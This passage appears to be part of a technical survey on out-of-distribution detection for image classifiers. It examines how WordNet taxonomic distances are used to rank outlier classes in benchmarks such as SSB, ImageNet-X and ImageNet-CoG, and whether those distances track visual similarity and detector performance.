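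Path lengths are also whole numbers, so the minimum gives thousands of outlier classes only a handful of different distances. The sum distinguishes the classes much more finely, and so does the minimum when the pairwise measure is Lin's or Jiang and Conrath's.

On balance, the minimum seems to suit detection better than the sum. Detectors usually miss an outlier because it looks like a particular ID class, and the maximum softmax probability likewise depends mainly on the best-matching class. The sum measures how far a class lies from the training set as a whole. Its advantage is that an error in a single pairwise distance hardly changes it, whereas one wrong link can determine the minimum.

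### Uneven depth and multiple parents

The number of levels above a class depends partly on how the taxonomy's editors divided up a subject. If they had placed two extra nodes between animal and fish, fish would be 5 links from each of the three animals and 8 from violin. Its minimum would rise from 3 to 5 and its sum from 15 to 23, the same as viola's, although nothing about fish had changed. With a thousand ID classes, each extra level directly above an outlier adds 1 to its minimum and 1,000 to its sum. An extra level high in the tree, above many outlier and ID classes, distorts the ranking less because it lengthens many paths together and leaves paths within that branch unchanged.

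In a taxonomy as large as ImageNet's, an additional level affects measures based on information content less, because it barely changes the share of nodes under a broad category such as animal. However, these measures are sensitive to how many classes the taxonomy lists. If the toy tree gained 20 species of fish, animal would cover 27 of 33 nodes instead of 7 of 13. The Lin similarity of beagle and robin would fall from 0.24 to 0.06, and that of beagle and poodle would rise from 0.57 to 0.69, even though no path between dogs and birds would change. Estimating p from text, as Resnik did, avoids this problem but makes the measure depend on how often people write about a thing, which has no obvious connection with how often it appears in photographs.

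WordNet isn't strictly a tree, since a node can have several parents. In Resnik's example, nickel and gold share the ancestors "metal" and "chemical element". Neither ancestor is below the other, so there is no single lowest common ancestor. Path length uses the shortest route, and Resnik's measure uses the ancestor with the higher information content. Wu-Palmer needs an extra rule, because a node with two routes to the root can have two depths.

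An additional parent can only shorten paths, but it affects the sum and the minimum differently. Suppose the toy taxonomy also listed viola under a new node, "antique", directly below artifact. Viola's route to the root would be shorter, so its distance to each animal would fall from 7 to 6 and its sum from 23 to 20. The minimum would stay at 2, because no ID class is an antique. The minimum falls only when a new link places an ID class closer than the old minimum, and a single such link can move an outlier from far to near.

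Some researchers first cut the graph down to a tree, which can distort the distances more than the extra parent did. In *Not just a matter of semantics*, Brust and Denzler (2018) do this where a measure requires it, by removing a node's links to the parents with the fewest successors. If antique had more classes beneath it than stringed instrument, their procedure would keep viola's link to antique and cut its link to stringed instrument. Viola would then be 5 links from violin, and its minimum distance would be larger than that of fish. Reproducing a ranking therefore requires knowing the version of the taxonomy and any clean-up of this kind, as well as the published distance formula.

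A related problem is that a word used as a label can have more than one meaning. Resnik's measure gave "tobacco" and "horse" a similarity of 8.26, above the 7.63 for "tobacco" and "alcohol", because "horse" is also slang for heroin. ImageNet's labels avoid this because they are WordNet nodes, but Brust and Denzler had to match each CIFAR-100 label to a node before they could compute distances.

### Grading a classifier's mistakes

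The same distances also measure how bad a misclassification is. Mistaking a beagle for a poodle is a smaller error than mistaking it for a violin. A mistake involves only the true class and the predicted one, so researchers don't need to aggregate over the ID classes. They average the distance over the mistakes.

Shalev, Adi and Keshet (2018), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Multiple Semantic Label Representations*, trained a detector to predict word vectors instead of class labels, hoping that its mistakes would be closer in meaning to the true class. They measured this on CIFAR-100 by the average Wu-Palmer similarity between the predicted and true classes, which was 0.513 with five sets of word vectors and 0.506 for an ordinary classifier. An ensemble of ordinary classifiers reached 0.512, so the word vectors themselves made little difference.

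In *LCA-on-the-Line*, Shi, Gare and colleagues (2024) define the distance of a mistake as the information content of the true class minus that of its common ancestor with the predicted class. To compute p, they give every class in the classification task the same probability and add these up towards the root. They prefer this to depth because depth is vulnerable to an unbalanced tree. The distance then reduces to log₂ n, where n is the number of training classes under the common ancestor. In the toy tree, the distance is log₂ 2 = 1 for calling a beagle a poodle, log₂ 3 = 1.58 for calling it a robin, and log₂ 4 = 2 for calling it a violin, regardless of violin's depth.

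Shi and colleagues computed this distance for the ImageNet mistakes of 75 models, 36 trained on class labels and 39 trained with text, and tested whether it predicted accuracy on other test sets. These sets show ImageNet classes as sketches, as artworks, in adversarially selected photographs or in unusual settings. They call the sets out-of-distribution, but the classes are familiar and the shift is covariate, so the experiment concerns classification rather than the detection of outlier classes.

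| Test set | Correlation with ImageNet accuracy | Correlation with LCA distance |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-v2 (new photographs, similar style) | 0.98 | 0.58 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.28 | 0.90 |
| ImageNet-R (artworks and other renditions) | 0.14 | 0.88 |
| ImageNet-A (adversarially selected photographs) | 0.09 | 0.84 |
| ObjectNet (unusual settings) | 0.52 | 0.96 |

(All correlations are absolute values. A lower LCA distance goes with higher accuracy.)

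A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet labels had an accuracy of 73.3% on ImageNet and an average LCA distance of 6.54. A CLIP model with a similar network had a lower ImageNet accuracy, 57.9%, but also a lower distance, 6.33, and it was more accurate on ObjectNet (39.8% against 31.6%). By the formula above, the typical common ancestor for a mistake covered about 93 training classes for the ResNet-50 and about 80 for CLIP. CLIP's mistakes were therefore only slightly more sensible, which is weak evidence that it has learned the taxonomy much better.

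Part of the pooled correlation also comes from mixing two families of models. Among models with similar training, Shi and colleagues found that ordinary ImageNet accuracy already predicted accuracy on most of the other sets. The advantage of the LCA distance is that a single line fits both families. WordNet may not be essential to this. When they replaced WordNet with hierarchies built by clustering the image features of each of the 75 models, the average correlation was 0.93 on ObjectNet and between 0.66 and 0.77 on the sketches, artworks and adversarial photographs. On ImageNet-v2 it was 0.82, compared with 0.58 for WordNet.

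## Benchmarks that rank outlier classes with WordNet

Turning a ranking of outlier classes into a benchmark requires choosing where to cut the ranking and which images to test on. Outliers from outside ImageNet-1K work with any classifier already trained on the usual 1,000 classes, while outliers from inside it usually require training a new classifier without them. The benchmarks also differ in whether a near outlier is one that is close to a single ID class or close to the ID classes on average. As the toy tree showed, these two criteria can give different results.

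### The Easy and Hard sets of the Semantic Shift Benchmark

For the ImageNet part of the Semantic Shift Benchmark (SSB), Vaze and colleagues used all 1,000 ImageNet-1K classes as ID. They took the outliers from ImageNet-21K-P, a cleaned version of ImageNet-21K that drops the smallest classes and keeps about 11,000. Excluding the ID classes leaves roughly 10,000 candidates. They sorted these by their summed path length to the ID classes and selected 1,000 distant ones as the Easy set and 1,000 close ones as the Hard set. Each set has 50 test images per class, for a total of 50,000, the same number as the ID test set.

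The two methods tested were the maximum logit and ARPL, both with a ResNet-50. For each class, ARPL learns a point in feature space that represents everything the class is not.

| Detector (2021) | ID accuracy | AUROC, Easy | AUROC, Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit | 78.8% | 78.7% | 72.8% |
| ARPL | 78.2% | 79.3% | 74.0% |

The maximum logit scores 5.9 points lower on the Hard set than on the Easy set, and ARPL scores 5.3 points lower. These differences aren't large for two sets chosen to be far apart in a ranking of 10,000 classes. The Easy set is also not very easy. For comparison, the maximum softmax probability (MSP) reached 85.2% on the far datasets of OpenOOD v1.5, also with a ResNet-50. Those datasets differ from ImageNet in style as well as in class, which probably makes them easier to detect. The summed distance may also have put some outliers into the Easy set even though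 they have a close relative among the ID classes, as it would with viola in the toy tree.

For comparison, Vaze and colleagues tested on 1,000 randomly chosen outlier classes and then on 10,000. The AUROC fell by only about 0.6 points, roughly a tenth of the difference between Easy and Hard. They used this to criticize "openness", an older measure of difficulty that depends only on the numbers of ID and outlier classes. The criticism is fair, but a small change is to be expected. A pooled AUROC is a weighted mean over the outlier classes, so drawing more classes at random from the same candidates doesn't change its expected value. If the class AUROCs had a standard deviation of 15 points, the mean over 1,000 random classes would vary by about 0.5 points from draw to draw, so the 0.6-point drop could be chance. The comparison is therefore evidence against openness, but it gives little support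 to WordNet distance.

Vaze and colleagues also compared classifiers from several families, including convolutional networks and a vision transformer. More accurate classifiers were generally better at detecting outliers, with a correlation between accuracy and AUROC of 0.63 on Easy and 0.88 on Hard. Within the ResNet family, the correlations were 1.00 on Easy and 0.99 on Hard. The difference between 0.63 and 0.88 is therefore probably due to differences between the families rather than to accuracy mattering more for near outliers. The experiment doesn't show why the differences between families matter more on Easy.

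Their explanation for the general trend is that classifiers with lower test error tend to be better calibrated, meaning that their confidence matches how often they are right, so low confidence is a better sign that an image is an outlier. If a detection method comes with a better training recipe, its gain may come from the recipe, so researchers should compare detectors on equally accurate classifiers.

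### Holding out parts of ImageNet-1K

Kim, Koo and Hwang (2021), in *A Unified Benchmark for the Unknown Detection Capability of Deep Neural Networks*, took both the ID classes and the near set from ImageNet-1K. The ID classes are the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet, with images at full resolution. A remaining class is a candidate for the near set if it lies anywhere below the parent of an ID class in WordNet. For example, the parent of the ID class plunger is "hand tool", so can opener, which is also below "hand tool", is a candidate. The ID class lawn mower adds no candidates because its parent, "garden tool", has no other ImageNet-1K class below it.

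This rule produces 406 candidates. Kim and colleagues drew 200 of them at random for the near set and discarded the other 206. The remaining 394 classes, which have no such relation to an ID class, form an external set. Researchers use this set, rather than the test outliers, to tune detectors or to train those that need example outliers.

The far outliers come from three other datasets: Food-101 (dishes), Caltech-256 (objects) and Places365 (scenes). Kim and colleagues looked up the class names in the part of WordNet that contains the ImageNet-1K classes. They removed a class if its name matched an ImageNet class, or if its WordNet node had an ImageNet class as a sister, ancestor or descendant. This left 32 food classes, 45 object classes and 82 scene classes. The AUROCs below are for a ResNet-152 trained on the 200 ID classes.

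| Detector (2021) | Near | Food | Objects | Scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 77.5% | 80.7% | 83.1% | 83.3% |
| MSP, average of five networks | 79.1% | 80.7% | 87.0% | 84.9% |
| Outlier exposure | 79.2% | 81.3% | 84.9% | 84.8% |
| ReAct (caps large activations) | 75.3% | 68.2% | 85.5% | 86.3% |
| OpenMax (adds a probability for "unknown") | 75.6% | 67.5% | 88.0% | 86.0% |
| Energy (fine-tuned on the external set) | 77.9% | 63.5% | 84.5% | 77.7% |

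The object and scene images are mostly easier to detect than the near set, as the grading predicts, but the food images are not. They are much harder than the near set for ReAct, OpenMax and Energy, and by FPR@95 they are harder for all eleven detectors compared. MSP, for example, accepts 87.5% of the food images and 82.3% of the near ones.

The selection procedure may be partly responsible. It removes a dish only if the dish's name matches a node in the WordNet tree, so some of the food may count as far from the ID classes only because it has no matching node.

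Kim and colleagues built a smaller version from CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes come in 20 groups of five, such as flowers or household furniture. In each group, two classes are ID and three are near outliers. The MSP had an AUROC of 72.2% on the near classes, 70.5% on scenes and 70.7% on textures, so these two far sets were slightly harder than the near one. Outlier exposure raised the AUROC on textures to 97.7%, but its AUROC on the near classes was 71.1%, slightly below the MSP's. Its training outliers did not overlap with the ID or near classes, and training on them evidently did little to help it detect outliers that share a group with an ID class.

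Linderman, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used a more finely graded benchmark in *Fine-Grain Inference on Out-of-Distribution Data with Hierarchical Classification*. They chose nodes at different depths in the WordNet tree of ImageNet-1K classes and held out every class below them. They called the outliers coarse if the chosen node was at depth 3 to 6, medium at 7 to 10 and fine at 11 to 15. The three groups contain 74, 101 and 54 classes, which leaves about 770 for training.

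Depth works as a grade here because it limits how closely an outlier can be related to the remaining classes. In the toy tree, if everything under dog is held out, the beagle's closest relative in the training set is the robin, and their lowest shared ancestor is animal. If only the beagle is held out, its closest relative is the poodle, and their lowest shared ancestor is dog. The grade depends on the nearest ID class, as the minimum distance does, rather than on the sum. But WordNet's depth is uneven, and only the branches that reach depth 11 can supply fine outliers, which probably come mostly from the finely divided animals.

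| Detector (2023) | Fine | Medium | Coarse |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 74.3% | 79.3% | 80.4% |
| ODIN | 76.3% | 79.8% | 82.0% |
| MOS | 74.7% | 74.0% | 87.1% |
| Hierarchical classifier, path probability | 72.9% | 79.4% | 82.4% |
| Hierarchical classifier, mean entropy | 63.5% | 76.6% | 84.5% |

For the MSP, the difference between coarse and fine is 6.1 points, close to the difference between Easy and Hard in SSB. Five of those points separate medium from fine, which leaves only about one between coarse and medium, so a class four or five levels higher in the tree is not always much easier to detect.

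MOS sorts the ID classes into groups and gives each group an extra "other" class. It is the best detector for coarse outliers, the second best for fine ones and the worst for medium ones. No detector in the table is the best at all three levels.

The hierarchical classifier makes a separate decision at each node and multiplies the probabilities along the path, so that

P(beagle) = P(animal) · P(dog | animal) · P(beagle | dog).

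Its second score averages the entropy of the decisions along the predicted path. An unfamiliar dog breed may raise the entropy of only the last decision, and averaging it with several low-entropy decisions hides the increase. This could explain the 63.5%. Linderman and colleagues suspect instead that the deep, unbalanced tree made the classifier hard to train. A tree with only two levels raised the overall AUROC for this score from 74.3% to 79.8%, which is consistent with both explanations.

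They also question whether flagging a fine outlier is the best response. Given an image of an unknown bird, a classifier could answer "bird", which tells the user more than a warning does. On a smaller benchmark with 100 classes, their classifier assigned the correct ancestor to 73% of outlier images. Its accuracy on ID images was 74%, compared with about 83% when it always had to name a class. But 15 of the 17 outlier classes in this benchmark were coarse, so the correct answer was often a very general category.

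The newest of these splits, ImageNet-X, puts classes with the same WordNet parent on opposite sides. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (Noda, Miyai and colleagues, 2025) groups the 1,000 ImageNet-1K classes under their 558 immediate parents and divides each group between ID and outliers. Each side has 500 classes and 25,000 test images. For example, Dalmatian is an ID class and Great Pyrenees is an outlier. Noda and colleagues designed ImageNet-X partly in response to ImageNet-Protocol, an earlier ImageNet split. They consider its ID and outlier classes so different in meaning that detectors score close to the maximum.

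Not every outlier class in ImageNet-X has a sister among the ID classes. The 1,000 classes fall under 558 parents, so at least 116 parents must have only one class; if fewer did, the total would exceed 1,000. Each of these classes has no sister to place in the other set. ImageNet-X therefore tests detectors mostly on near outliers and has no separate group of far outliers for comparison.

### Counting similar classes as ID

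The benchmarks so far treat a class close to the training set as a hard outlier. Recalcati, Garcea and colleagues (2024) argue in *Toward a Realistic Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that some such classes shouldn't count as outliers. Their classifier recognises the 365 kinds of scene in Places365, and the outliers come from ImageNet. If it labels a photograph of an alp "mountain" or a mountain tent "campsite", the label is acceptable to the user, even though "alp" and "mountain tent" are not Places365 classes.

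They matched the scene labels to WordNet nodes, partly by hand, and measured similarity by averaging three scores: the inverse of the path length, Wu-Palmer, and Leacock-Chodorow, which uses the logarithm of the path length. Three thresholds, T40, T45 and T50, count 56, 90 and 140 ImageNet classes as ID and the rest as outliers. Leacock-Chodorow has no upper bound, so it could dominate the other two scores, which run from 0 to 1. They excluded unbounded measures for this reason when they later analysed the classifier's mistakes.

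They also made a version by hand, which counts 356 ImageNet classes as ID and adds images from SUN397, another collection of scenes. OODL, the last detector in the table, fits a boundary around the ID images in feature space.

| ImageNet classes counted as ID | MSP | Maximum logit | ODIN | OODL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (32 shared classes removed) | 64.4% | 69.8% | 65.7% | 71.3% |
| 56 (T40) | 64.0% | 68.9% | 64.8% | 70.9% |
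| 90 (T45) | 63.4% | 68.1% | 63.8% | 70.2% |
| 140 (T50) | 62.3% | 66.3% | 62.3% | 69.5% |
| 356, by hand, with SUN397 | 69.6% | 75.9% | 72.4% | 67.5% |

Counting the similar classes as ID lowered the AUROC slightly, though it might have raised it if those classes had been hard to detect only because they resembled scenes. In T50, ImageNet supplies 7,000 of the 25,250 ID images, or 28%. If the scene photographs keep their AUROC of 64.4% against the remaining outliers, the added ImageNet images must have an AUROC of about 57% for the MSP's overall figure to fall to 62.3%. The classifier is only a little more confident about classes that are similar to a scene according to WordNet than about the other ImageNet classes.

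WordNet is poorly suited to this comparison. A bed is not a kind of bedroom, so WordNet's "is a kind of" links place the two far apart, even though a photograph of one often shows the other. Recalcati and colleagues found many such pairs in the classifier's predictions, such as animals that it assigned to a veterinarian's office. In the version labeled by hand, people counted far more ImageNet classes as ID than any of the WordNet thresholds did, and OODL went from the best AUROC to the worst. The other detectors' higher AUROCs are harder to interpret, because real scenes from SUN397 make up most of the ID images in that version. Recalcati and colleagues also warn that the hand labels may reward the classifier's biases.

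### Five levels for transfer learning

ImageNet-CoG has the most finely graded set of classes, but it measures transfer learning rather than out-of-distribution detection. Sariyildiz and colleagues began with the 21,841 classes of ImageNet-21K and removed the ImageNet-1K classes, their ancestors, everything under "person" and some potentially offensive classes. They then kept only classes with at least 782 images and no other eligible class below them, which left 5,146. They ranked each of these by its highest Lin similarity to any ImageNet-1K class and divided the ranking into five levels of 1,000 classes, with small gaps between levels.

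To test a network trained on ImageNet-1K, a researcher freezes it, extracts features for the images of one level and trains a linear classifier on them. The classifier's accuracy indicates how useful the features are for classes the network never learned. Every level has 1,000 classes and about as many images as ImageNet-1K, so accuracies are comparable across levels. Sariyildiz and colleagues tested 31 networks and reported similar observations when they ranked the classes with other measures, including Wu-Palmer and Jiang-Conrath.

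The expected order of difficulty is the reverse of that in detection, because a distant class should be hard to learn from features meant for other classes but easy to flag as unfamiliar. A detection benchmark could still use the same five levels. They would improve on SSB by ranking classes by their nearest relative in the training set, and by showing whether difficulty changes steadily with distance or only at one end.

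### Recent results on SSB-hard

Many recent detectors use CLIP's shared feature space for images and text. The simplest is MCM, for which the user lists the names of the ID classes. The detector applies a softmax to the similarities between the image and each name and takes the maximum. Noda and colleagues tested nine CLIP-based detectors on ImageNet-X and on two sets of outliers for the full ImageNet-1K. One set combines iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O, and the other combines SSB-hard and NINCO. SSB-hard is much larger than NINCO, so it probably dominates the result.

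| Detector (2025) | Far datasets | SSB-hard and NINCO | ImageNet-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 90.5% | 63.7% | 74.3% |
| GL-MCM | 92.1% | 67.4% | 75.4% |
| NegLabel | 94.8% | 70.4% | 72.2% |
| EOE | 93.1% | 67.9% | 77.1% |
| CLIPN-A | 93.8% | 82.5% | 77.1% |
| CoOp | 92.4% | 67.5% | 76.6% |
| LoCoOp | 93.5% | 67.8% | 73.7% |
| NegPrompt | 92.7% | 76.9% | 81.0% |
| IDPrompt | 90.4% | 60.4% | 67.4% |

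All nine detectors exceed 90% on the far datasets, but only CLIPN-A and NegPrompt exceed 72% on the pool that includes SSB-hard. In 2021, the maximum logit of an ordinary ResNet-50 reached 72.8% on SSB's Hard set. The two sets of outliers are not identical, so small differences in score mean little, but most of the nine show no visible advantage over the maximum logit on near outliers.

NegLabel shows how a detector can gain on far outliers alone. It adds a list of negative labels, words from WordNet chosen because they are unrelated to the ID classes, and computes

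S = A / (A + B),

where A adds up exp(similarity / τ) over the ID labels, B does the same over the negative labels, and τ is a constant. A photograph of a texture may match a negative label well, which raises B and lowers the score. A photograph of a Great Pyrenees matches "dalmatian" much better than any word chosen for having nothing to do with dogs, so its score stays high. NegLabel is the best of the nine on the far datasets and the second worst on ImageNet-X, where it does worse than MCM.

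SSB-hard and ImageNet-X also rank the detectors differently, although both are supposed to be near ImageNet. The rank correlation is 0.85 between the far datasets and the pool that includes SSB-hard, 0.63 between that pool and ImageNet-X, and 0.22 between the far datasets and ImageNet-X. These figures are imprecise because they come from nine detectors, but they suggest that classes close to ImageNet on average, like those in SSB-hard, make a different test from classes with a sister class in the training set.

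Noda and colleagues also found an exception to the link between accuracy and detection. On camera-trap photographs of wild animals, with the species divided at random, CoOp raised accuracy from 7.6% to 40.8% by learning its text prompts from a few labelled images. Its AUROC was 71.4%, lower than the 76.4% for MCM, which uses the same score without that training.

*DynProto* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) learns about outliers during the test. It stores the features of images that look like outliers, grouped by the ID class that the model predicts for them. It then clusters each group, averages each cluster into a prototype, and compares new images with these prototypes and with averages of the ID training images. The method works with CLIP and with ordinary image classifiers, and SSB-hard is one of its near test sets. Its reported AUROC on ImageNet with CLIP is 4.7 points above that of the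 strongest earlier method, but this figure is not specific to SSB-hard. Benchmarks with 50 images of every outlier class may favour the method, since a detector in use could encounter an unfamiliar object only once.

### Outlier classes in the pretraining data

A model can be trained on a benchmark's outlier classes even when those classes are not among the ID labels. Vaze and colleagues noticed this with their vision transformer, which did not follow the trend between accuracy and detection on either Easy or Hard. Its developers had pretrained it on ImageNet-21K, which included labeled classes from both outlier sets, and then fine-tuned it on ImageNet-1K.

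Fine-tuning removes those labels from the output, but not necessarily what the network learned from them. Li, Lu and colleagues argued that nothing in training leads a classifier to learn features that separate its own classes from unknown ones. But a network pretrained on both wolves and dogs has been trained to tell them apart. If it is then fine-tuned to classify dogs and gives wolves a low score, it may be recognising wolves, so the score is little evidence of how it would respond to an animal absent from both stages of training. The advantage may be greatest for near outliers, because ordinary ID training separates them worst.

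The transformer's results are not enough to measure this effect, because the transformer differs from the convolutional networks in both design and training data. A controlled test would pretrain the same network twice, once with the outlier classes and once without. Linderman and colleagues avoided this problem by training every model from scratch, because the available pretrained models had already been trained on their held-out classes. Their longest runs on ImageNet-1K took about 52 hours on two GPUs. Training from scratch is manageable for a ResNet-50 but not for a model the size of CLIP.

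Most of these outliers are hardly novel to CLIP, because its training captions came from the web and very likely mention both dalmatians and Great Pyrenees. When a user gives CLIP a list of ID names without further training, ID and outlier classes differ only in whether their names are on the list. ImageNet-X then measures how well CLIP detects that an image matches nothing on the list. This ability is useful, but a high score would not show that CLIP can detect a kind of object absent from its training data.

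Exposure to the outlier classes during training doesn't guarantee good detection either. MCM scored only 63.7% on the pool with SSB-hard. It compares an image only with the ID names, so what CLIP learned about the outlier classes can have little effect on the score. Detectors that add labels or prompts for outliers can use more of that information, and the two best results on the pool came from such detectors. Comparing them with a ResNet-50 trained only on ID classes therefore partly measures differences in training data.

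## Does taxonomic distance predict visual difference?

Ranking outliers by taxonomic distance assumes that classes far apart in a taxonomy look different, and that detectors catch images more easily the more those images differ from the training images. If both assumptions hold, outlier classes farther from the ID classes in the taxonomy should be easier to detect. WordNet arranges words by meaning rather than appearance, so without these assumptions there is little reason to expect distance in its tree to predict how well a detector works.

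### Why two correlations need not chain

Even if both premises hold on average, the conclusion may not follow. Let a be the correlation between taxonomic and visual distance across outlier classes, and b the correlation between visual distance and ease of detection. The correlation between taxonomic distance and ease of detection is then

r = ab + p · √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)),

where p is the partial correlation, meaning the correlation between taxonomic distance and ease of detection that remains after allowing for visual distance. It can take any value from −1 to 1. If a and b are both 0.6, this becomes r = 0.36 + 0.64p. When visual distance is the only connection between the other two, p is 0 and r is 0.36. But r can be as low as −0.28, in which case taxonomically distant outliers would be slightly harder to detect than close ones.

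*When is correlation transitive*, a LessWrong post, points out that if X correlates positively with Y, and Y with Z, then X and Z are guaranteed to correlate positively only if the squares of the first two correlations sum to more than 1. If those two correlations are equal, each must exceed about 0.7. The post also argues that X and Z tend to correlate positively on average, provided the variables are in some sense generic.

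Taxonomic distance can correlate with visual distance, and visual distance with ease of detection, without taxonomic distance correlating with ease of detection. This can happen if a detector responds only to backgrounds. Suppose the visual distance between classes is 0.6 × (difference between the objects) + 0.8 × (difference between the backgrounds), where the two differences are uncorrelated and have the same spread. If taxonomic distance matches the object difference perfectly and ease of detection matches the background difference perfectly, then visual distance has a correlation of 0.6 with taxonomic distance and 0.8 with ease of detection, but the correlation between those two is zero.

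This also happens in real data. A column published by Good Morning America takes an example from a 2001 article by Langford, Schwertman and Owens about New York Yankees batters. Players with more triples tended to have more base hits, and players with more base hits tended to have more home runs, but players with more triples did not tend to have more home runs.

*Using Correlation in Studies of Studies* (Safer and Watson, 2008) considers what follows when the two known correlations come from different studies, as they do in the evidence on outliers. The formula assumes that all three correlations describe the same classes, but researchers have tested the two premises on different images and with different networks, so the real uncertainty is greater than the formula indicates.

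### Visual distance across ImageNet

In *Visual and Semantic Similarity in ImageNet*, Deselaers and Ferrari (2011) ran an early large test of the link between taxonomy and appearance. They used 9.4 million photographs in nearly 15,000 categories and described each with GIST, which records the strength of edges at several orientations and scales in each cell of a 4 × 4 grid. They measured the visual distance between two categories as the average distance from the mean description of one to the description of each image in the other. They compared this with Jiang and Conrath's distance, using each category's share of the images as its probability, and left out pairs in which one category contains the other.

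Visual distance rose steadily with taxonomic distance, but the shape of the curve depended on whether the backgrounds were included. On this scale, carnivores are 3.87 from primates and 9.04 from fish.

| Taxonomic distance | Whole photographs | Objects cropped from their backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10 | rises slowly, because categories such as dogs and horses share backgrounds | rises quickly |
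| 10 to 20 | backgrounds become more varied | rises more slowly |
| Above 20 | rises faster, because the settings differ radically | levels off |

Beyond a certain taxonomic distance, objects stop looking more different, although their settings keep getting more different. A detector receives the whole photograph, so the setting may help it detect far outliers, but it is then detecting an unfamiliar scene as much as an unfamiliar object. The levelling off in visual difference fits Linderman and colleagues' finding that coarse outliers were only about one point easier to detect than medium ones using the maximum softmax probability (MSP).

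The curves show averages, which can look smooth even when individual pairs of classes vary widely. Deselaers and Ferrari grouped about 109 million pairs, drawn from nearly 15,000 categories, into 100 bins. With roughly a million pairs per bin, even a correlation of 0.1 would produce a clear upward curve. They report no correlation coefficient, so their result supports the premise for large groups of classes but doesn't show how reliably taxonomic distance ranks individual classes.

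Another of their experiments suggests that taxonomic distance adds little to comparisons of individual images. They tried to decide whether two photographs showed the same kind of object by finding the 400 most similar ImageNet photographs for each. Adding up the taxonomic distances between the categories of the two sets of neighbours gave an AUROC of 63.8%. Comparing how often each category occurred in the two sets gave 74.7%, and comparing the original photographs directly gave 67.4%. However, the sum includes 160,000 pairs of neighbours, many of which are bound to be irrelevant, so it may be a poor way to use the taxonomy.

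### Ten measures on CIFAR-100

Brust and Denzler put numbers on the link in 2018, using all pairs of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100. They computed five semantic similarities from WordNet. Two count links, two compare the sets of ancestors of the two classes, and one is based on Jiang and Conrath's distance. They also computed five visual similarities:

- the mean squared difference between pixels
- the mean absolute difference between pixels
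- SSIM, an index of structural similarity designed to reflect human judgement better than pixel differences do
- the distance between GIST descriptions
- how often five small ResNets confused the two classes

For the first four measures, they compared every test image of one class with every test image of the other and averaged the results. They then rescaled all ten measures to run from 0 to 1 and averaged the five of each kind.

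The average rank correlation was 0.89 among the semantic measures and 0.17 among the visual measures. The semantic measures agree partly because they all use the same tree, so they would also share any error in it. The disagreement among the visual measures is a more serious problem for the argument, because two researchers who rank classes by "visual distance" could get almost unrelated rankings if they use different measures.

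Brust and Denzler found a rank correlation of 0.23 between the combined semantic and visual measures, compared with 0.17 for a baseline based only on whether two classes are identical. When they shuffled the class labels in the taxonomy, the correlation with visual similarity disappeared. They concluded that WordNet carries some information about appearance beyond the fact that different classes look different, but that the relationship is weak.

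The small gap between 0.23 and 0.17 makes the taxonomy look less informative than it is. The baseline gets all of its correlation from the 100 pairs, out of 10,000, that match a class with itself. With so few of these, even a perfect ranking of them at the top can reach only √(3 × 0.01 × 0.99) = 0.17. Solving the earlier formula for p removes their effect:

p = (0.23 − 0.17 × 0.17) / (1 − 0.17²) ≈ 0.21.

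Nearly all of the correlation therefore remains among pairs of different classes, which are the only pairs that matter for outliers. But a correlation of 0.21 is still low, since taxonomic similarity accounts for only about 4% of the variation in the visual ranking.

Some exceptions are easy to understand. Orchids and sunflowers are close in WordNet because both are flowers, but they don't look much alike. The three strongest disagreements in the other direction all pair "forest" with an animal. WordNet places them far apart, but photographs of the animals usually have forest-like backgrounds. Brust and Denzler suspect that these disagreements come from reducing an image to one label, since a full description of a deer among trees would have much in common with a description of a forest.

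Semantic similarity had a stronger link with classifier confusion than with the combined visual measure.

| Rank correlation between | Value | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic and visual similarity | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| Visual similarity (without confusion) and confusion | 0.21 | not given |
| Semantic similarity and confusion | 0.39 | 0.21 |

After the same correction for identical classes, the 0.39 becomes about 0.37. If the taxonomy affected confusion only through visual similarity, multiplying the first two correlations would give about 0.05. Most of the link between taxonomy and confusion must therefore bypass the visual measures used here. (The calculation is approximate, because the combined visual measure in the first row includes confusion.)

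Brust and Denzler attribute the stronger link to the network's capacity for abstraction, which resembles the way a taxonomy groups specific things under general ones. The classes may also look alike in ways that the other four measures miss. Two photographs of dogs in different poses have few matching pixels, but a network can learn to respond to the muzzle and ears in both. Either way, the taxonomy seems to predict similarity in learned features better than similarity in raw appearance. This is encouraging for taxonomic rankings, because detectors use learned features or outputs computed from them.

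However, confusion is only a partial substitute for difficulty of detection. It is measured between pairs of training classes, which the network has learned to separate. The network has not learned to separate an outlier class from the ID classes, so it may confuse them more often than one would expect from the confusion rates between training classes.

The images and measures also limit the experiment. CIFAR images are only 32 pixels wide, and shifting an image by one pixel can considerably change its pixel distance from other images. An average of thousands of such distances probably reflects typical colour and brightness more than shape. Apart from SSIM, Brust and Denzler avoided visual measures modelled on human judgement, because people may not separate appearance from meaning. They also warn that networks trained to distinguish classes may learn to ignore real visual differences. Anyone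 testing the premise therefore has to choose between crude visual measures and ones that may already contain semantic information.

### Class similarity in trained networks

Later studies mostly chose learned features. Filus and Domańska (2025), in *How CNNs and ViTs perceive similarities between categories*, examined 42 networks trained on ImageNet-1K, of which 24 were convolutional networks and 18 were vision transformers or hybrids. They needed no images, because the last layer of a classifier already contains a vector for each class. The logit for class k is

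z_k = w_k · h + b_k,

where h holds the activations just before the logits, w_k is the vector of weights for class k, and b_k is a constant. If two classes have weight vectors pointing in similar directions, the same features raise both logits. Filus and Domańska used the cosine of the angle between the vectors as the learned similarity of the classes and compared it with a WordNet similarity based on path length.

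| Network | Spearman correlation with WordNet | Kendall correlation with WordNet |
|---|---|---|
| MobileViT-small | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| DeiT-B | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| Swin-B | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| VGG19 | 0.38 | 0.27 |

The Kendall correlation compares how often two rankings agree and disagree about which of two items comes first. For ResNet-50, the correlation means that if one pair of classes is closer in WordNet than another, it is also closer in the network about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Filus and Domańska also computed the cosine similarity between the complete tables of WordNet and network similarities, and it was above 0.8 for every network. But this measure is a poor guide to whether WordNet can rank classes, because MobileViT-small scored 0.82 with almost no rank correlation.

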